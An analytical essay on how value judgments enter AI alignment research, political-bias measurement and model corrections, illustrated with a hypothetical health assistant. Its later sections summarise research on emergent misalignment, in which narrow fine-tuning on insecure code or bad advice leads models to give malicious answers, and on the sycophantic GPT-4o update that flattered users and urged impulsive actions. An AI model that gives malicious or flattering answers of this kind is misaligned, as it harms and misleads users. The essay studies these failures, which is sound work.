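Dung applies this idea to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He argues that a claim that a method makes a model better aligned mixes fact and value, because it presupposes a view of which behavior is desirable. Researchers often say a model should be helpful, harmless and honest, but people disagree about what each word requires and what to do when two of them conflict.

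Values can affect even general claims about how training works. Suppose long, demanding answers are often more helpful than raters think, because they are worth the effort of reading. Training on the raters' scores would then be a poorer way to make models helpful than it seems. Two researchers who disagree about the value of such answers could study the same ratings and model and reach different conclusions about whether the method had succeeded.

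Dung's main example in support of his diagnosis is a 2022 paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues on training models with human ratings. They reported that developers can combine the method with training in skills such as programming "without any degradation in alignment or performance". Bai and colleagues let paid raters decide what counted as helpful or harmless. They acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help settle how a model should behave, but they considered the raters' judgments sufficient for studying "technical alignment". They did not present their main results as depending on that assumption. The abstracts of the other empirical alignment studies that Dung uses as examples do not describe any of the studies' assumptions as ethical or normative. He chose this small sample himself and grants that only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is.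 He also exempts some research, such as basic work on how very simple systems function.

### Speaking conditionally

Researchers could reply that they can leave the meaning of "helpful" open and claim only that, *if* the raters' preferences define helpfulness, a given method makes a model more helpful. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had a version of this idea in 1961. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing a standard and judging by it, from estimating how far it meets a given standard, and he wanted scientists to stick to estimating. Betz defends conditional claims for similar reasons. Peters, a more recent critic of Alexandrova, argues that such claims leave values no role except in choosing what to study.

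Conditional claims are useful even to people who reject the definitions they depend on. Suppose the overseers count an answer as harmful if it leads to a hospital admission within 30 days, and find that an adjustment lowered the share of harmful answers from 2 percent to 1 percent. Someone who rejects this definition can still accept the finding, because it rests on evidence alone, and can see exactly where she disagrees with the company.

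Dung accepts that researchers could speak this way in principle but finds that they do not do so consistently. He thinks that, besides naming a measure, researchers should identify the choice of measure as an ethical assumption, present their main results as depending on it, and mention that reasonable people might choose another. Reporting a "harmlessness" score without these caveats encourages readers to take it as a plain fact.

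Alexandrova's more basic objection is that somebody still has to choose the definition. Scientists could adopt their community's definition, but its members disagree. They could report results under every definition, but there are too many. Some traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God, for example, and others with a meditative state. Leaving out the implausible ones requires a value judgment. Scientists could also leave definitions to philosophers or the public, but new value questions keep arising during the research. The overseers who count hospital admissions will soon have to decide whether to include an admission that saved the patient's life.

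She adds that scientists may know more about values because they know the facts. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they have seen how orphans fare in institutions. Similarly, a pharmacist who has seen dizziness keep older patients at home may understand harm better than someone who has only thought about what the word means.

These objections limit what the conditional reply can do, but they do not refute it. The reply makes a value choice visible, but someone still has to make that choice. Dung warns that stating every value assumption this way may produce an unmanageable web of conditions, so he recommends it for a few important and disputed ones. Unlike a researcher, a company that trains a model cannot stop at publishing results under three definitions of harm, because the reward it uses in training has to combine them into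 one score or leave some out.

### One set of answers, three verdicts

Suppose a city is debating a tax on sugary drinks. Good evidence shows that the tax would reduce diabetes, but only 40 percent of residents expect it to. The health assistant's overseers ask it 100 questions phrased as a supporter might ask them ("How much would this tax cut diabetes?") and 100 matching questions phrased as an opponent might ("Isn't it a myth that this tax would cut diabetes?"). In each group, 60 of the assistant's answers say that the tax would reduce diabetes and 40 say that it would not. The two groups of answers are equally long, detailed and polite.

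| Definition of "unbiased" | What the overseers find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored prompts | 60 percent of answers to each side say the tax would work | Unbiased |
| Agreement with expert evidence | 80 of 200 answers are wrong, and all 80 understate the tax's benefit | Biased against the tax |
| Match with the spread of public opinion | 60 percent of answers say the tax would work, but only 40 percent of residents think so | Biased in favor of the tax |

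The overseers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to adjust the assistant, and in which direction. Retraining it to say in all 200 answers that the tax would reduce diabetes would eliminate the wrong answers but widen the gap between the assistant and the public from 20 to 60 percentage points. Retraining it to match the public would close the gap but raise the number of wrong answers from 80 to 120. Either version can treat both sides equally, but so could an assistant that wrongly denied the benefit in every answer.

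For this question, most people would probably choose agreement with the evidence, since we can learn little about diabetes from a poll of residents. An adjustment that removed the 80 wrong answers would be an epistemic correction, because the overseers could justify it by the evidence alone, without calling the old answers biased.

But residents may also ask whether the city *should* adopt the tax. The evidence cannot settle this, because people differ about how to weigh better health against higher prices and the freedom to drink what they like. Even an assistant that takes no side and writes only true sentences has to decide how much space each side gets. It could treat the sides equally by giving each half. If 40 percent of residents favor the tax, it could instead match public opinion by giving supporters 40 percent of the space and opponents 60 percent.

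Researchers have applied several such definitions. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares a model's leanings with public opinion polls. Other researchers start from what users perceive. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. They also found that a small change to the prompt can make many models' answers more neutral and more trusted.

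Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that accuracy is not a sufficient standard, because people can deceive with true facts. He defines a neutral answer as one that the same percentage of each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Suppose 90 percent of the tax's supporters and 60 percent of its opponents approve of one answer, and 70 percent of each approve of another. Stray's definition favors the second answer, even though its average approval is lower if the two sides are equally large (70 percent instead of 75). His definition therefore also contains a value judgment, that equal approval is worth a lower average, which he openly bases on ideas about democratic deliberation.

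### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) in October, and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) five weeks later. By then President Trump had issued executive orders demanding AI free from ideological bias, and Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's announcement as coming during his administration's campaign against "woke AI".

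OpenAI looked for five faults in individual answers: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. For each topic, it wrote five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Anthropic instead compared pairs of answers. It gave a model opposing requests on the same topic, such as persuasive essays for each party's health policy, and checked whether both answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

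| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | About 500 questions on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | 0 to 100 percent, higher is better |
| Results | o3 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107 at worst; GPT-5 models about 30 percent lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89, Llama 4 66 |

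The two tests can give different results for the same model. If a model wrote equally thorough and equally inflammatory answers for angry users on both sides, Anthropic's comparison could rate it even-handed, while OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying each user's stance. Neither result would be a mistake, because the companies are measuring different things that people call bias.

The five faults OpenAI lists also include terms that need further definition. To penalize one-sided coverage, the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score a perfect zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT's political answers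 are biased.

Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing perspectives (46 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5) and how often they refused a request (5 and 3 percent, respectively). The comparison with other companies' models was not entirely equal, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the results. It also says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

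Even a written definition left room for interpretation. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same material, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude rejected them. The two graders still agreed on 92 percent of individual pairs, compared with 85 percent in a similar test with human graders. This agreement shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could share an interpretation that many people would reject.

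Scores on Anthropic's test have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The score rose because the model treated requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion more equally. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, says that Anthropic reported 99 percent for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site also ran a small test in which an outside grader rated two of these models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs.

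Other measures give a very different picture. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reports that the Washington Post tested leading models on divisive questions and found that they consistently favored left-leaning arguments. The design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. An earlier Grok had scored 96 percent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. A model can argue equally well for both parties and still favor one when forced to choose. OpenAI objected that Convovo used a developer interface and that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about ordinary use, but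 a voter who insists on a name might reasonably care about the forced choice.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how a company can mix claims about truth with claims about what is good for people. The update included a reward for thumbs-up clicks and changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the model's flattery worse.

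OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" is a complaint about honesty, and often about truth. If a patient tells a health assistant that she no longer needs her blood thinner and the assistant agrees, a pharmacist can show from her medical record that the answer is false, and can correct it without taking a view on how she should live.

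Other complaints do not depend on any false statement. In its longer account, OpenAI worried that the model urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and also mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance. Suppose the same patient is furious with her doctor and the assistant replies, "You have every right to be angry, and only you can decide what to do." Nothing in that reply is false, but it may encourage her to stop taking a medicine she needs. Whether the assistant should calm her down, argue with her or respect her anger depends on what is good for her and on how far a company should try to influence her.

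The claim that the update improved ChatGPT was therefore mixed. The update was an improvement judged by the reactions of users who tried it before launch. OpenAI later concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Researchers could find out how users feel after a year of flattery. But Alexandrova's three conceptions of well-being could still lead to different verdicts, since a user might enjoy the flattery and be satisfied with her life while losing friends who disagree with her.

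OpenAI did not report in either account how often the flattering answers contained false statements, so readers cannot tell how much of the withdrawal was an epistemic correction. The company did acknowledge that the question was partly one of preference, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control over the model's personality so that they could make some of these choices themselves, but OpenAI would still choose the default for everyone who did not change the settings.

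### When the model settles the meaning

Overseers often leave the interpretation of a disputed word to the model. They may tell it to avoid "biased" answers, or have it judge whether another model's answers are "harmful", without choosing a meaning for the word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it.

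The paper cites research showing that models asked for "unbiased" answers tend to ignore differences between groups. On some views of fairness this is right, but on others it is unfair to treat people alike when their situations differ. Suppose a sleeping pill stays in women's bodies longer than in men's. An assistant that gives everyone the same advice about driving the next morning treats the sexes alike but puts women at greater risk. If it just calls this advice unbiased, a patient can't tell that the word could have meant something else. The paper calls this "normative smuggling" because the model replaces the user's standard with another and the result looks neutral.

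As a result, people may not think about what they mean by a word or learn that it has other interpretations. Borderline cases may also go unnoticed. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, but a plain "yes" or "no" hides that. If many people rely on the same few models, one interpretation may become the default and others may gradually fall out of use.

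Judges and officials also settle the meaning of disputed words, but they usually follow a recognizable procedure and give reasons, and people can appeal. A model applies its interpretation to far more cases, and users often treat its answer as final. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models frequently have to pick one meaning to be useful, and that this is often harmless. Their paper is conceptual, so it identifies a risk but does not measure how often users are harmed.

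More precise rules would solve part of the problem. A company can define "harmful" as causing physical injury, but some injuries will still be too slight or indirect to classify clearly. Other researchers had several models apply Anthropic's constitutional principles to the same scenarios, and in 85 percent of them the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. The researchers treated the disagreement as a defect and proposed clearer rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people would disagree too, and they would be even more concerned if all the models had agreed, because the value choice would then be harder to notice.

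One system they describe has a model judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ. This would help the health assistant's overseers find cases in which "harmful" is unclear. But it would not alert them if the model interpreted every paraphrase in the same disputed way, for example by always counting a longer life as better than a more active one.

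## Whether a change to facts leaves values alone inside the model

Suppose pharmacists correct 5,000 of the health assistant's answers, changing only facts about medicines, and the overseers retrain it on the corrected set. The overseers justify the adjustment by evidence alone, so it is an epistemic correction. In 100 test conversations, patients say they would rather accept a higher risk than live with a side effect. The assistant supports their choice in 60 of these conversations before the retraining and in 40 afterwards. None of the 5,000 answers dealt with such a choice, and nobody intended the drop in support.

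This example is imaginary, but researchers have found that training aimed at facts can change the values a model expresses, and vice versa.

### Why the effects of training spread

Training corrects a fact by adjusting weights, many of which the model also uses to answer questions on other subjects. Different adjustments could make the pharmacists' 5,000 answers more likely. One might affect only what the assistant writes about particular medicines. Another might make it more cautious about everything, which would fit the answers equally well if most of them advised caution.

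In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared each model's internal activity before and after it learned harmful behavior from narrow training data. They did this both on prompts like those in the data and on unrelated test prompts. The changes on the two kinds of prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can change a model's manner without affecting its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model answers from real conversations, making the tone warmer while preserving the meaning and factual content. They trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers.

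The warm versions made more mistakes than the originals on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

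To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 7.0 points. A system prompt asking for warmth produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

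The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company relying on those tests would have concluded that it had changed only the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training and that the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth.

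A model can also keep its information but report it less faithfully. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims matched the facts it had seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for immediate user satisfaction lowered the score from 0.575 to 0.269, while the model's own estimates of the truth, which Jeffrey would call its probabilities, changed much less.

### Training for fifteen values

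Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried a wider range of values. They used existing sets of paired answers, in which people or models had marked one answer as better. For each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, privacy, creativity and deception, they selected pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and trained eight open models, of 8 to 13 billion weights, to prefer that answer.

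Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly moved. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, varied more. Averaged over the 15 values, they fell 5.6 points for one raw pretrained model and rose 4.2 for a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions. Training for honesty raised these scores in instruction-trained models. On most of these measures, the researchers changed the values a model expressed without much effect on its factual answers.

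Other behavior did change. Models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more harmful requests, and those trained for deception or violence refused fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more. Training for any of the 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate users more, even when the value had no obvious connection to either, as with privacy.

Some of these side effects have sources other than shared weights. When Arora and colleagues measured refusals and human-like language, the trained models also had a system prompt with instructions to express the value, so some of the change may be due to the prompt. The training pairs were also not pure examples of one value. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in about 77 percent of the samples on average, but in only 38 percent of those for empathy. If honest answers in the data also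 tended to be kind, a model trained on them would learn both traits.

### From wrong answers to malicious ones

The most dramatic side effects come from training on bad answers. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first published in February 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. A user who complained about her husband, for example, might be told to hire a hitman. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers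 was about 50 percent.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply, not only on their content. A helpful assistant could write insecure code on request, but would not hide the flaws from the user.

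Bad advice is closer to a false statement than insecure code is. According to a summary by Betley and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and found misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The training data combined factual errors with disregard for the user's safety, so the results do not show which of the two mattered.

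*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), covers subjects in which the harm is less obvious. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, defined as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and correct answers did not cause misalignment.

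To explain this, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of recurring patterns, or features. One feature that became more active after the bad training also responds strongly to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. When the researchers strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned versions made such answers rarer. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious or sarcastic one makes the wrong answers in the training data more likely but also affects how the model answers everything else.

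Their results also include some evidence of separation. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm did increase factual errors. It is also unclear how much of the internal mechanism different models share. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), earlier work found similar internal directions in separately trained models but did not establish that the same components produce them.

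### Attempts to repeat the result

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o but found it much less often in 12 open models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code and compared the results on 240 new prompts. They also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice.

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
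|---|---|---|
| Open models that became broadly misaligned | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 12 of 12 |
| Average share of the task learned before misalignment appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Cases avoidable by stopping early, with at least 90% of the task learned | 5 of 7 | None |

The two models that became misaligned in both training runs on code were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion weights. In most of the code cases, developers could have stopped training early and kept nearly all of the new skill without the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, based on experiments with a different model.

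The medical result matters more for a health assistant, but it is harder to interpret. Many of the 240 prompts concern harm and safety, so a model trained to give reckless medical advice may do badly on them simply because they resemble its training. Only 7 of the 12 medically trained models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA. In the code experiments, only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. An overseer who tested for only one of these problems would often have missed the other.

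The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it, and part of the disagreement is about what to count, as with the borderline liver slides. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original 20 percent came from eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate for the same answers changes substantially with the grader or cut-off used, and that the rate does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

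### Whether correct data changes values

Correcting an assistant's facts means training it on right answers, so one of OpenAI's experiments is closer to an ordinary correction than those that train on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent, so training on accurate statements about health also changed how the model answered questions about power, crime and other people.

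The repair was incomplete. The model that received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that received secure code, and some kinds of misaligned behavior had not fully returned to their original levels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several other remedies that suppress the behavior without removing it. In one study, three remedies made the behavior rarer, but it still appeared in response to certain cues, some harmless.

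Part of the rapid recovery may also be an artifact of answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model of 14 billion weights alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They did not repeat OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o, so that result may still hold, but it needs the same check.

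In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts and three model sizes, and removed the little political content they found in the data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The left-leaning preference was strong on labor unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes.

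Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the lean. Differences in style seemed to explain it for only one of the four collections. Some political statements, such as those on climate change, also contain factual claims, so a preference for truth could legitimately favor one side. The researchers had no scores from the same models before the training on facts, so the lean may have come from pretraining. Nearly any training may also shift a model's political answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training often changed models' scores on political questionnaires, whatever the training texts were about.

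For the health assistant, these results suggest that accurate corrections are unlikely to make it malicious but could change its tone, caution or political leanings. Errors in the corrections are a more serious risk. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when the share of wrong answers reached a quarter. Pharmacists probably wouldn't make that many errors, but an automated source might. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small, and the most striking results come from data in which every answer was bad.

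### Classifying by reason and by effect

People can classify an adjustment by the overseer's reason for making it or by its effect on the model. Epistemic corrections are defined by the reason, so the retraining on 5,000 corrected answers is one. Its effect, however, was to change both facts and values, because the assistant also became less willing to support patients' choices. Training for warmth is the reverse case. The developer does it because people like friendly answers or benefit from them, but the effects include more wrong answers about medicine.

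Each method has a weakness. If an adjustment counts as a correction only when it affects none of the values the model expresses, there may be hardly any corrections left, because almost all training has some side effect. The pharmacists' work would then be classed with a deliberate campaign to discourage patients from taking risks. If only the reason for the adjustment counts, a company could call a change purely factual while its patients receive noticeably different advice about how to live.

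Someone who classifies corrections by the reason for making them could reply that we judge other corrections this way. A publisher who corrects a dosage table has made a factual correction even if the new figure frightens some readers. The comparison is fair for the effects of learning a true fact. But readers of the table can see what changed and decide how to respond, while the assistant's patients may get different advice on a subject the correction didn't cover.

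The two classifications also agree once the overseers know about the side effect. Suppose they see, before deciding whether to release the new version, that support for patients' choices has fallen from 60 conversations in 100 to 40. The pharmacists' evidence justifies correcting the facts, but not accepting this loss. The overseers might reasonably decide that fewer dangerous errors are worth the loss, or that the assistant was too permissive before. Either way, the release depends partly on a judgment about what is good for patients, so it is a value choice by reason as well as by effect.

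### Side effects that overseers can foresee

On Douglas's account of responsibility, overseers cannot avoid that conclusion by not looking for side effects. She holds scientists responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of error, even unintended ones. A side effect of training differs slightly from a consequence of error, because it can occur even when every correction is accurate. But the overseers also accept, on incomplete evidence, the empirical claim that the retraining leaves the assistant's other behavior unchanged. If that claim is false, patients bear the consequences, so the argument from inductive risk applies to it directly.

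Overseers' ability to foresee side effects has improved quickly. Betley and colleagues write that their first results surprised even researchers in the field, so a company that ran into the same problem in 2024 could plausibly have said it didn't know the risk. After the work published in 2025 and 2026, a company that trains a model on unchecked medical advice, or makes it warmer without retesting its accuracy, no longer has that excuse. Some side effects may also be predictable in a particular model. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts, measured before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

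Even if the overseers foresee possible side effects, they must decide how hard to look for them. To be 95 percent confident that the retrained assistant gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 questions outside pharmacology, they would need about 3,000 answers without a single harmful one. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. How much certainty they should seek depends on how bad the harm would be and on how many patients receive wrong answers about medicines while the testing continues.

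Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles limits what the overseers may do with this knowledge. An unwelcome change in the assistant's tone is not evidence about whether two medicines interact, so the pharmacists should not alter their finding because of it. But the overseers may consider the change in tone when they decide how to apply the finding. They could stop training earlier, add examples of good conversations about patients' choices, or leave the weights alone and have the assistant look up interactions in a database.

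## Tests for telling a correction from a value choice

Suppose a drug maker sponsors a health assistant, and the assistant's overseers must decide whether it should call the sponsor's painkiller safe to take with a blood thinner. It seems reasonable for them to consider how badly a false reassurance could hurt a patient, but not to call the combination safe because the sponsor wants it to be. Even philosophers who reject the value-free ideal condemn this kind of wishful thinking, so they need a rule that allows some uses of values and excludes others.

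### Values as weights and values as evidence

Douglas's rule depends on the role a value plays. In a *direct role*, the value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to run an experiment because it would make monkeys suffer. In an *indirect role*, the value only helps the scientist decide whether the evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Douglas accepts direct roles when scientists choose a project, a method, or what to do with their results. She allows only the indirect role when they describe data or judge a hypothesis.

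Suppose the evidence makes it 95 percent likely that patients can safely combine a painkiller with a blood thinner. An overseer who finds 95 percent too low, because a mistake could cause a hemorrhage, uses her concern for patients indirectly. If she decided the combination must be safe because so many patients with arthritis need it, she would use that concern directly.

Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that the two cases involve different values. In the first, the overseer considers how good or bad it would be to believe the claim if it is true and if it is false. In the second, she considers how good it would be for the claim to be true. A person with cancer, for example, is better off believing that she has it, although having it is bad for her. In the formula for the acceptance threshold, C/(B + C), B is the benefit of a right answer and C is the harm of a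 wrong one. Both are values of the first kind, and no term represents how good it would be for the drugs to be compatible.

An adjustment can satisfy Douglas's rule and still be a value choice. If the overseers raise the assistant's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 because hemorrhages are terrible, Douglas would consider this a legitimate use of their values, but they are not merely correcting an error. Her rule helps people recognize illegitimate value choices, but they need another test to recognize corrections.

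### Two motives for one threshold

People can also read the rule in more than one way, as Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, objects. On a logical reading, which he traces to Hempel, it matters whether someone treats a value as evidence for a claim or uses it only to set the standard for accepting the claim. On a reading based on consequences, a value plays an indirect role if it concerns the results of a mistake, and a direct role if it concerns results that someone intends to bring about. (Elliott also discusses a third reading, which separates believing a claim from accepting it as a basis for action.)

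Elliott imagines a regulatory scientist who hates the chemical industry and picks a method that tends to overestimate the danger of chemicals. Similarly, suppose two overseers both want to raise the health assistant's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 for calling herbal supplements safe. One fears that a false reassurance could injure a patient, while the other wants the supplement makers to lose sales.

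The colleague changes only how much evidence the assistant needs. He leaves every probability as it is and does not treat his dislike as evidence that supplements are dangerous. On the logical reading, his dislike therefore plays an indirect role, which Douglas permits. On the reading based on consequences, it plays a direct role, because he intends the lost sales, which would occur even if the assistant never made a mistake. Patients would get the same answers whichever overseer made the adjustment, so nobody could detect the motive by testing the assistant.

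Elliott suggests two ways to sharpen the reading based on consequences, but they can conflict. The first counts a value's role as indirect only if the value concerns the results of error. The second counts it as indirect if the value concerns foreseen but unintended results. Suppose an overseer hesitates to let the assistant confirm an insulin shortage because patients might hoard it. The hoarding would be an unintended result of a true answer, so her concern plays a direct role under the first version and an indirect role under the second.

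Douglas replies that the distinction is mainly logical and concerns whether the evidence is sufficient for a claim. She also suggests looking at how people respond to new evidence. If an overseer worries only about mistakes, her worry should matter less as the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose new trials raise the probability that a supplement is safe from 0.95 to 0.995. The assistant should now call it safe, and if the colleague then demands 0.999, the others have reason to be suspicious. Elliott had objected that this check can take a long time and that the colleague can always say he considers a mistake especially serious. Douglas answers that other people then have reason not to rely on him, either because he misuses his values or because they don't share his view of the risk. A company could shorten the wait by having overseers write down in advance what evidence would change their minds.

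Elliott asks a more basic question, which is why harm from mistakes should count when other consequences do not. Douglas's answer rests on a duty not to be reckless or negligent. Someone who thinks scientists should bring about the best results overall would also count the benefits and harms of correct claims, and so would have no reason to draw the distinction. Philosophers disagree about whether an argument that counts those benefits and harms is still an argument from inductive risk. Magnus quotes Ted Richards, who says it is not, but Magnus himself holds that the possible benefit of a true belief matters as much as the danger of a false one. The threshold formula supports Magnus, since nobody can calculate C/(B + C) without B.

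### Other places to draw the line

In *The new demarcation problem* (2022), Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt argue that philosophers should look for a rule that distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate influences of values within science, instead of continuing to debate the value-free ideal. The title refers to the old demarcation problem, which was to distinguish science from non-science.

In *Environmental justice, values, and scientific expertise* (2012), Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte prefer a rule that depends less on motives. As Douglas summarizes it, non-epistemic values must not conflict with epistemic ones when scientists design, interpret or report research that is ethically and practically permissible. An overseer who made the assistant friendlier but caused it to give more false answers would break this rule, even if she meant well. Douglas objects that people may find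 out only in hindsight which choices helped them reach the truth. This objection is weaker for a language model when overseers can compare its accuracy before and after a change, but it still applies to questions without a known answer.

Other proposals begin with the purpose of the work. In a later paper that Douglas discusses, Elliott argues that a value may influence a conclusion if it serves the goals that have priority in that setting and the scientists state those goals openly. For example, researchers who need a quick result may prefer a fast test to a more accurate one. Overseers could use a quick check for an urgent drug recall and a slower one for the assistant's general advice. But a company whose main goal was to keep users talking could justify flattery in the same way.

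Hicks (2014) therefore wants philosophers to draw more on ethics and to evaluate the goals themselves. He argues that a pharmaceutical company that puts profit above good science undermines its own purpose, which is health. On this view, the company behind the health assistant could not defend flattery by pointing out that it increases use. Douglas sees a danger in all proposals that rely on having the right values, because people with admirable values might feel entitled to reject an unwelcome claim even when the evidence strongly supports it.

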